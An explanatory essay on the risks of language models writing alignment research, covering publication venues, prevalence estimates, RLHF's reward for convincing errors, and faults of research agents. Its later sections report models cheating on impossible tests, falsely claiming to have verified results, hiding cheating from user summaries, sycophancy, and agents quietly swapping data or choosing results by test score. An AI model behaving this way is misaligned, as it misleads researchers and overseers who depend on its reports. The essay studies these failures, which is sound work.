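# Risks of using language models to write alignment research

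## Alignment research, where it appears and how language models are used in it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Most of it now concerns language models ("models" for short), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Alignment researchers also use models to fix grammar, turn notes into prose, write code, and lately to carry out whole studies. They are therefore often studying the same kind of system that they use to do the research.

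Alignment research mostly produces experiments on models, mathematical results and conceptual arguments. In an experiment on "weak-to-strong generalisation" published in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on answers from a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a system more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two models the strong one recovered.

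A 2018 paper on AI debate by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei shows mathematically that if two AI debaters both play perfectly, a judge with a modest (polynomial) amount of computing time can correctly settle any question in a class called PSPACE. The same judge can settle only questions in NP when checking a single unopposed answer, and most computer scientists believe NP is a much smaller class.

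The theorem doesn't settle whether debate between real AI systems would lead a real human judge to the truth, which is a conceptual question. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses "conceptual" for research that people must evaluate before any experiment or formal method can test it. He counts the debate paper as an example, along with Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its overall approach to safety. Research can stop being conceptual in this sense. As models have improved, researchers have found ways to test some ideas they could once only argue about.

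### Where the work appears

Much alignment research reaches readers without passing through a journal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a preprint, a paper that its authors make public before peer review. It is on arXiv, the server where most computer scientists post their preprints. It cites a mix of sources that is ordinary for the field: a post by Christiano on the Alignment Forum, one by Joshua Clymer on LessWrong, an entry on Anthropic's alignment blog, two Anthropic system cards, a podcast interview, other preprints and some journal articles.

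LessWrong is a public discussion forum. Its moderators look at a new user's first submission before it goes live. Once they have approved a user, later posts appear without further human review, although software now screens them for model-written text. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the moderators concede that their judgement is fallible and that they often disagree among themselves, which is one reason they list what they reject where anyone can see it. After publication the checks are votes and comments. The Alignment Forum is a sister site on which only members can post directly, and members or moderators can promote a LessWrong post to it if they think it relevant and good. Some alignment writing, Carlsmith's essay included, also appears on the Effective Altruism Forum. There, as Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, explain, moderators review a new user's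 first post or comment and then choose between the front page, a less visible personal blog and a ban. ("LLM", in these titles, stands for large language model.)

Volunteer experts, helped by automatic classifiers, check that arXiv submissions meet basic standards. This process, called moderation, quickly decides whether a submission may appear and does not assess whether it is correct. The *AI Policy* (2026) of SocArXiv, a separate server for the social sciences, describes that server's screening as taking "much less effort than peer review". Anyone can cite a preprint the day it is posted. Its authors can post a corrected version but are not required to.

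A laboratory decides what goes on its blog, so only colleagues check a post before publication, if anyone does, and readers seldom learn how much checking they did. At conferences, several outside reviewers read each paper before the organisers decide whether to accept it. Of these routes, conferences are the only one where independent experts are supposed to go through the whole argument before publication.

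People in the field read and cite a lot of work that no referee has seen, partly because a conference decision takes months, and the models under study go out of date in that time. Referees are also scarce. Carlsmith remarks, in another context, that alignment is a young field without many experts who can give feedback. And a piece on strategy or a possible threat often doesn't fit the format of a machine-learning conference. A forum post can get thorough criticism, sometimes better than referees would have given, but only if the right person happens to comment.

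### Degrees of model use

"Written with AI" covers very different practices. In the mildest, the author writes the text and a model corrects it. In the discussion under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), a LessWrong moderator placed the limit of light editing somewhere between line edits to a few scattered sentences and rewrites of several sentences in a row. Text beyond that limit can reasonably be called model-written, meaning that its wording comes largely from a model, regardless of who had the ideas.

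Drafting from an author's notes is the next step up, and authors differ widely in how closely they review the draft. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) at Google DeepMind, described his routine in that discussion. He dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, asks it to keep his voice, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He named four popular posts of his that he had made with substantial help from a model. The ideas in them are his, and he says most of the phrasing is too. Tremlett and Francis give an example of what they discourage, in which a user hands a model a list of bullet points and posts the output unedited, having hardly read it.

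When a newcomer writes up a long chat with a model, the ideas themselves may have come from the conversation. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide for such people, describes a growing number who wrongly believe they have made an important discovery with a model. Some of them lack the training to check what the model told them. Critics call much of the resulting text "slop", meaning fluent output with little or faulty substance.

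The most autonomous use of language models in research is the research agent, a model with tools that plans, runs and writes up research over many steps. Trehan's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous research and the work behind a model-written paper on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI, accepted the paper. More often, people still set the direction. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current agents optimise measures that humans chose, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did, or build test environments and monitor the outputs of other models.

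Nobody appears to have measured how common any of these uses is in alignment research. The closest evidence covers science as a whole, and most of it doesn't distinguish between degrees of use.

The highest estimate is for biomedicine. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) examined about 1.19 million open-access papers for 379 words that had become unusually frequent since ChatGPT's release. They projected each word's 2018–2022 trend forward to estimate the share of papers, *p*, that would contain it if nobody used models. If the actual share is *q*, at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of the papers must have had a model's help, because that many would be needed to raise the share from *p* to *q* even if every model-assisted paper contained the word. For example, "these" was projected to appear in 33% of abstracts in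 December 2025 but appeared in 50%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of the abstracts had a model's help. Sets of words give tighter bounds than single words, and the best set gives a lower bound of 89% for full papers in December 2025, compared with 19% for 2023 as a whole.

The 89% includes papers in which a model polished only one paragraph, so it doesn't separate editing from drafting. The method also assumes that human vocabulary would have kept to its old trend, but people may be picking up the words models use most, or avoiding them. Rates also differ sharply by country. For 2025, they were 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. Since a good deal of alignment research comes from the United States and Britain, its rate could be lower. But alignment researchers work with language models every day, so it could just as well be higher.

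Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length and found signs of language model use in 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections. Scientists seem to use models most where they interpret their results.

Most alignment preprints are in computer science. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Among computer-science papers other than reviews, the share that Pangram flagged rose from 2.7% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2025. It flagged none of the test papers from 2020–2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, so false alarms probably don't explain the rise. A second method, based on adjective frequency, gave 18.9% for 2025. The gap between these figures and 89% is smaller than it looks, because Holzwarth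 and colleagues' figure for abstracts alone is 53% for the whole of 2025, and their method also picks up light editing, which a detector of generated text may miss.

LessWrong's own detector misses some drafting by language models. According to a moderator, it gave all four of Nanda's posts a score of zero, so a count based on the detector would have recorded them as human writing.

Surveys can distinguish degrees of model use because researchers report how they use models, but the surveys with a usable breakdown are old. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) summarises two from early 2024. In one, 25% of researchers used models to edit their writing, and 9% used them often for rewriting, summarising or drafting text. In the other, which covered 20 countries, 13% used a model to proofread drafts and 12.5% to produce a first draft. Models have improved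 a great deal since then, so these figures are better treated as historical than as estimates for 2026.

The evidence on newcomers' chats and on research agents is weaker than even an old survey would provide. When LessWrong's moderators introduced their *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* in March 2025, they described an increasing number of posts that looked model-written, but gave no rate. Trehan's paper is a single case, and its venue existed to receive such papers.

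### Crisp tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

How much this matters depends on how easily someone can check the result. Bowkis and colleagues, borrowing from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code that runs an experiment, have a clear criterion of success on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such a criterion. Fuzziness alone is not a great obstacle, since people can reliably recognise a picture of a bus even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

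Alignment research involves many decisions that are hard to supervise because researchers cannot directly measure the property they care about. A team trying to make a model more capable can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment team wants to know whether a deployed model would do something harmful that its developers never intended, and it can't safely find out by putting a powerful system where it could cause serious harm. It therefore relies on indirect evidence from tests of honesty, signals inside the model, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and trials on weaker and safer models. Each of these can produce a clear number, but someone must then judge what the number implies about the system in the world, and that judgement is hard to supervise.

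Research tasks that look well defined also require judgement. When an agent searches for bad behaviour in another model, it has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to build, how to interpret the results and what to report. A reviewer can't check these choices just by confirming that the code runs.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about a large part of the field. He thinks empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have a fairly good record of telling sound work from unsound, and he sees a decent record in mathematics too. He worries most about conceptual work, which people can test only by thinking and arguing, and where disagreements last a very long time, as they do in philosophy. The two views differ on the interpretation of experiments. Carlsmith thinks a rival interpretation usually makes its own predictions, which another experiment can test.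 Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has often corrected itself this way, but they doubt that alignment can count on it, because the release of a dangerous system might be what exposes a mistake.

They agree on the last step, the overall safety assessment. Somebody has to judge from many pieces of research how likely an AI system is to be safe, and no experiment can replace that judgement. Carlsmith, too, regards it as at least partly conceptual.

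Models now write in this setting, and the first risk is that they produce an experiment, proof or argument that reads as competent but is wrong. The error can then spread as later authors cite the work, other models summarise it and someone builds it into a safety assessment. The quantity of text can also overload the moderators and reviewers who might have caught such errors, and delay careful work waiting in the same queue. These problems can arise without a model trying to deceive anyone. Deliberate sabotage of research by a model is a separate danger with its own remedies. Bowkis and colleagues also set it aside, and argue that undetected mistakes alone could lead researchers to release an unsafe system while sincerely believing it was safe.

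## Why training produces convincing errors

A model trained only to predict text makes all sorts of mistakes, and many of them are easy to see. Developers then train it further on judgements of its answers. This makes the model far more useful, but it tends to remove the mistakes that judges notice and leave the ones they miss.

### How training on approval works

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects outputs from the model and asks people to rate them, often by choosing the better of two. Asking people about every output would cost too much, so the developer uses their ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give. The first model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more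 likely. This cycle repeats many times.

Training rewards the answers that raters are predicted to approve, which are not always the correct answers the developer wants. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *c*, and raters approve a correct answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *f*. The share of answers they approve is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*. With *c* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4, they approve 60%. If the model improves so that *c* rises to 0.75, approval rises to 70%. Approval also rises to 70% if the model gets no better at the subject but its wrong answers become persuasive enough to raise *f* to 0.6. Training rewards the two changes equally, and the second may be easier to learn when the subject is too hard for the model.

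Raters score an error badly when they catch it, which makes the model less likely to repeat it, but an error they miss scores as well as a correct answer would. This push towards whatever the evaluator rewards, correct or not, is called optimisation pressure, and it does not require the model to intend anything.

Developers also train models on tasks that software can grade, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. This avoids the weaknesses of human raters, but a program can pass an incomplete set of tests without solving the problem.

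### An experiment from 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect without a prompt or reward designed to make the model mislead. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

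For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. They trained one on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, with two or three simple tests each.

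Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork then judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The team paid both groups more for correct judgements and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

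RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judgements a good deal:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
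| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In the first row, people did worse than chance.

The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain why evaluators got worse. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators did, depending on the set-up, which is too many to blame on a few gullible participants.

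Before RLHF, the reading model invented evidence that was sometimes nonsensical, and it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but its arguments were consistent and its made-up statistics looked authoritative. The programming model's code became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on running tests. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test a student wrote, but some from after RLHF passed all of the student's tests, although the model had never seen them. In one example, the evaluator accepted the later program even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

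Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem, because the training method was otherwise the same.

A detector that reads a model's internal signals was almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on a model trained with RLHF. A lab that can catch deliberate sabotage may therefore still miss errors that arise from ordinary training.

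The models in this experiment are now old. Both had about 7 billion parameters, and one was a version of Llama 2, from 2023. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so patient readers could find errors that readers under the experiment's time limits missed. The result therefore applies more directly to a moderator with a few minutes per post than to a referee with a few days. For a hard-to-supervise task, though, there may be no group of readers who can determine the correct answer, even with unlimited time.

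Later work partly supports the finding. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace test set, RLHF also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports a null result for a different behaviour, pretending to comply with a harmful request. Across six publicly available models, those trained on preferences did not fake compliance more than those trained only on example answers. With only six models, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. No direct replication of the 2024 experiment on a frontier model seems to be public, so the size of the effect in current systems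 is unknown.

### Why errors in automated research may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues extend this reasoning to research agents. They readily grant that human research contains errors as well, but they expect a model's errors to be harder to find, even in a single piece of work. (They make a separate argument about combining many pieces into an overall safety assessment.)

Bowkis and colleagues base part of their case on optimisation pressure. If developers train agents on people's ratings of research, the mistakes that remain in hard-to-supervise work will be ones that people overlook, and further training could make them even harder to spot. Human scientists also write to please referees, but Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on models is greater. That seems right, because a model receives many more ratings in training than a scientist does in a career. The 2024 experiment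 supports this part of their case best, because its models learnt to get past tests they had never seen.

They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make. In their example, an agent builds a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the researchers are looking for. Anyone who notices the file name can fix it in seconds, but a reviewer used to human work might never check it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could identify a test from its wording alone. This worry is plausible, but a strange mistake can also be easier to notice, and reviewers can learn to look for a new kind of mistake once someone has described it.

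A method for aligning AI systems far more capable than today's might rest on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb that a model has drawn from more data than anyone could read. People then couldn't check the argument for it at all. Bowkis and colleagues present this as a prediction.

They add that once agents design the measures they try to improve, a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that relies on it.

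Bowkis and colleagues cite current models that produce false but compelling proofs, present incomplete work as finished, and cheat on tests. An error has to be caught before anyone can cite it, so these examples show that models make such errors without showing that reviewers miss them. They say that many are still relatively easy to catch, but predict that this will change as people give agents work that is harder to verify. To test whether reviewers miss errors, they suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. The non-experts stand in for future researchers whose agents are more capable than they are, and the experts know the right answers.

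### Cheated tests and false claims of completion

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that bad behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder, and they cite two results on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. One is from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Two summaries of the card, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and a review by the website All Things How, give the same figure. Both add that the rate fell to 12.5% when the prompt told the model not to cheat, which Bowkis and colleagues leave out.

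Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also cheated 45% of the time by default, and the instruction lowered this to 25% and 37.5%, respectively. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that this model cheated 37.5% of the time without the instruction and 20% with it. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been as few as 40 attempts per condition, and small differences between models probably mean little. The drop for Opus 4.7 is large enough to suggest that the model can often tell cheating from solving, and that a good part of its cheating isn't simple confusion about the task.

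OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) confirms the other result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a near-final version of GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The model showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of this type, so the increase concerns one task. The 29% can't be compared with Anthropic's 45%, which counts attempts to cheat rather than false reports.

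Impossible tasks can arise in real research, because researchers often look for things that might not exist, such as a reliable sign that a model is lying. An agent that reports success whether or not it has found anything would be a poor assistant for that work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports mixed results for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest in its family. When OpenAI had it write the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations, it misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. In coding work inside the company, however, serious misbehaviour was more common than with GPT-5.5, though still rare. OpenAI saw the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results.

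In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. It had done neither; the script set the result equal to the known answer. The model admitted this when someone challenged it. A false claim of verification looks the same as a true one, so someone reading only the draft would have had no reason to challenge it.

In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In another test, the institute asked the model for impossibly good scores on machine-learning problems. The model often called its methods cheating in its private reasoning, then played them down or left them out of its summary for the user. METR, which measures the length of tasks models can complete on their own, detected so much cheating that it didn't consider its result for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

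OpenAI's account of Apollo's tests on GPT-5.6 gives no new figure for the impossible programming task, so it isn't clear whether the 29% has come down. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the flagship model it released in September 2026, calls Astra the company's most aligned model and describes a new test with difficult or impossible tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

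These false reports are borderline cases of honest error, because the model's own reasoning sometimes contains the truth. They still differ from sabotage. The AI Security Institute found no confirmed case in which GPT-5.6 Sol undermined safety research unprompted, and OpenAI attributes most of the misbehaviour to the model's greater persistence in finishing what users ask for. Given that explanation, the system cards don't show how much of the problem comes from training on approval. They measure how often models behave this way, and training on automatic tests could teach a model to claim success as easily as training on human ratings could.

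### Sycophancy

Earlier studies cited by Wen and colleagues found that raters also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Training on approval can therefore teach a model sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise its user even when the evidence doesn't support it. If an author asks whether a favourite hypothesis explains a surprising result, the model may say yes and then write a fluent draft arguing for it. In extreme cases, people come to believe in breakthroughs that did not happen.

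Developers report that this is improving. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, Anthropic found low rates of sycophancy in Opus 4.7. A related test, MASK, checks whether a model will contradict its own stated belief when a user or a developer's instructions push it to. The figure in the title of *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) apparently comes from this test. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 was more honest under such pressure than Opus 4.6 but gave way more easily than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.6 on questions that rested on made-up facts.

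Sycophancy may also be getting harder to see in some settings. OpenAI tests whether someone who reads a model's reasoning can tell that a user's opinion swayed its answer. On moral questions, the influence was harder to detect in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, because the newer model more often discussed the question without mentioning the user's suggestion. It was easier to detect in the newer model on medical questions where the patient had proposed a diagnosis. These results don't show how often users' opinions sway either model.

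All of this is weak evidence about errors in research writing. The tests use questions about facts, diagnoses and moral dilemmas, where a wrong answer is usually easier to identify than an overly generous reading of an ambiguous experiment. Most of the figures also come from the companies that sell the models.

### Slop or scheming

Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) takes up John Wentworth's argument that slop is a likelier path to disaster than scheming, the subject of much of the work on AI risk. In Wentworth's scenario, a laboratory builds an AI system that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks the system how to align a far more powerful successor. The system produces a plan that looks fine at first glance but doesn't work. The team has little experience with the problem and can't safely build the successor to test the plan, so it concludes that it has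 a solution. The laboratory goes ahead, and nobody finds the mistake until it is too late.

Demski finds this plausible, partly because of his own attempts to use models for mathematics. He would describe a technical problem and get back a proof in which one step assumed the conclusion. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and those from OpenAI's o1 fooled him for longer.

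He had expected a model that has learnt to write valid steps but can't solve the problem to write valid steps and fall short of the conclusion. Instead, the models he used reached the conclusion through a bad step, and he saw in them "a very high preference for convincingness over correctness". He suspects current training methods but says he doesn't know the full explanation. These are one researcher's impressions of models that newer ones have long since replaced, so they are more useful for recognising the pattern than for judging how often it occurs now.

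One commenter objected that an AI that produces slop simply doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas only sound good, the commenter argued, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, so no dangerous successor would appear. Demski answered that the two kinds of idea get different feedback. A laboratory can quickly test which changes make a model better today and discard those that don't. It learns about long-term effects much later, so the ideas it keeps are the ones that seem to work at first. Demski had watched a software developer call a new coding tool magic, then lose enthusiasm over a few hours as the developer moved beyond simple examples. As tools improve, he expects such disappointment to take months or years.

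The same objector doubted that it matters how early AI systems fail. If they can't solve the alignment problem, people will build the more powerful system whether the early systems produce a convincing false solution, admit defeat or scheme. Even without AI, people persuade themselves that the problem is solved. Demski conceded part of this. He wrote that his position depends on it being much better for an AI to say "I don't know" than to produce convincing slop, which is only true if the laboratory would listen.

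Demski's remedy met more resistance. He wants safety researchers to work on making models reason better and to publish what they find, even though this would also make AI more capable. Critics replied that understanding unfamiliar subjects correctly is the main ability AI still lacks before it becomes dangerous, so reducing slop would bring the danger closer as fast as it brought the help. Demski agreed that such work would probably speed up AI development, but he thinks the laboratories are racing anyway and would make fewer mistakes with models that reason honestly. He called the whole proposal conjectural.

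Some later evidence suggests that slop may not be due only to weak capabilities. The AA-Omniscience benchmark asks 6,000 expert-level questions and measures, among those a model fails to answer correctly, how often it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* reports a rate of 85.53% for GPT-5.5, against 49.87% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 led rankings of overall intelligence at the time, yet on this measure it was the least likely of the three to admit that it didn't know. However, answering factual questions is very different from planning how to align a superintelligence.

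## Errors in experiments that models run and write up

A model can make mistakes at many more points when it runs an experiment than when it answers a single question. In a typical machine-learning study, someone turns a question into a method, picks benchmark datasets, trains the method on one part of the data, scores it on another, decides which results to report and writes down what they mean. A mistake at any of these steps can make the paper's conclusion wrong, even if its tables match the code's output.

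*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two publicly available research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four such faults. Both ran on their default models, except that The AI Scientist v2 wrote code with OpenAI's o3-mini instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic was retiring. Those models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but a better model wouldn't remove the causes of some of the faults.

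Most public benchmarks appear in models' training data, so a high score on one might only reflect memorisation. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes. A rule combines several conditions, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place, and accepts only the rows that meet all of them. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the decision.

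### Benchmarks and test data

A researcher who tests a method only on easy datasets can make it look better than it is. Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets for the task, from very easy to very hard, gave them random names, and asked each system to pick four. Next to each name they listed the best score earlier methods had supposedly reached, which was higher for the easier datasets.

When the AI Scientist v2 was shown the earlier scores, it named its datasets in 350 of 1,000 research plans, and 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers. Without the scores, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from random choice. Agent Laboratory chose datasets by their position in the list, not their difficulty. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it chose datasets, it took the first four, although the order changed from run to run. Choosing by position doesn't inflate the results,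 but readers will usually assume that the datasets in a paper were chosen for a reason.

Test data are useful only if they stay out of training. Otherwise a method can memorise the answers and score well without learning anything that applies to new cases. To check whether the systems had used test data in training, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. With 20% flipped, even a method that has found the true rule should score about 80%, so a much higher score means something has gone wrong.

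Neither system peeked in its 20 runs, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data. The AI Scientist v2 used a smaller sample or data it had generated itself in five runs, four of which reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did much the same in two runs, according to its logs to speed up training or prototyping. This shortcut would be sensible in a first trial, but here it produced the results reported in the papers. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and some of the papers from The AI Scientist v2 didn't either.

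### Metrics and selective reporting

The same predictions can score higher or lower depending on the metric. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one weighting each example by the number of different shapes in it and the other by the number of different colours. They then mislabelled either 30% of the test examples with the most shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more, or 30% of those with the most colours, which lowers the colour-weighted score more. In the first case, a simple baseline method scored 68.0% when weighted by shape and 71.5% when weighted by colour. A system that favours good-looking results would report only the 71.5%.

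Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended mostly on the order of the two metrics in the prompt. When the shape-weighted score came first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, whether or not that score made the results look better. When the colour-weighted score came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 also often reported both, but in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, it used neither and substituted its own measure. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cherry-picking among metrics, though with ten runs per condition they could have missed a mild preference.

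The team did find cherry-picking among experiments. Both systems try several versions of an experiment, and an internal scoring step picks the one to report or develop further. That step has access to each version's test results, but it should rely on validation data, a separate portion that researchers set aside for making such choices. The team gave it sets of five candidates, then rearranged the test scores so that the better a candidate's training and validation results were, the worse its test result was. If the scoring step ignored test results, this change would not affect its choices.

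Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation results in 78.5% of trials before the swap and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. In 49.0% of trials after the swap, The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate that was worst on everything except the test data, a candidate it had never picked before the swap.

Choosing the method with the best test score makes it look more accurate than it is, even if nobody means to cheat, because every score is partly luck. Suppose 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on its own sample of 200 examples. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the best of the 150 will typically score between 78% and 79%. Few human researchers try 150 methods for one paper, but a small team of agents can do so in two days.

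Reporting only an agent's best run can also hide how unreliable it is. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluated agents on long research tasks. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when each model was scored by its average over three runs, but only 0.122 when each was scored by its best run.

In the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested, the bias came from the software around the model, which gave the scoring step access to test results. The developers could remove the bias by withholding those results, without improving the model.

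### What an auditor can find

A finished paper may show no trace of these faults. Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps to also see the code and the logs, which record what the system did at each step. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as an auditor and gave it either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs. For each kind of fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault was rare, they planted it. For leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

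| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage of test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Given only the paper, the auditor caught 47.0% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 44.3% of the sound ones. With logs and code, it caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 30.0%.

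The experiment's set-up may explain part of this gap. If the team planted leakage in the code and logs but left the paper unchanged, nobody could have found it by reading the paper. But readers of a real paper can't find leakage that way either when the text omits how the code split the data.

The false alarms are a more practical difficulty. If only one project in ten had a given fault, rather than half, the better-informed auditor would rightly flag about 8% of all projects and wrongly flag 27%, so more than three in four flags would be wrong. A person would still have to check the flagged projects, and would need the same logs and code to do it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both for research by autonomous systems.

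### Open questions

In those tests, people supplied the question, the data and the measures. Researchers usually have to choose these themselves, and an agent that follows every rule about test data can still choose them badly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

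One question, from alignment research, was posed by a team that includes researchers at the AI Security Institute. They asked whether one can break a language model's personality into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Such traits can affect whether a model cheats. The other question concerns TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes much less accurate on new data. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes in the data and work without access to the right answers.

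The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, rented graphics processors and web access. They did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The human team stepped in to work around a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. Before the runs, 9 of 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

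The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1.

The main claim of the alarm paper went far beyond the evidence. The agent tried six statistics based on the model's internal signals, found that none beat methods that don't use such signals, and concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions, which beat two earlier methods on data the agent had artificially altered. On data that had changed in the real world, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper did not compare the alarm with the earlier methods on those data.

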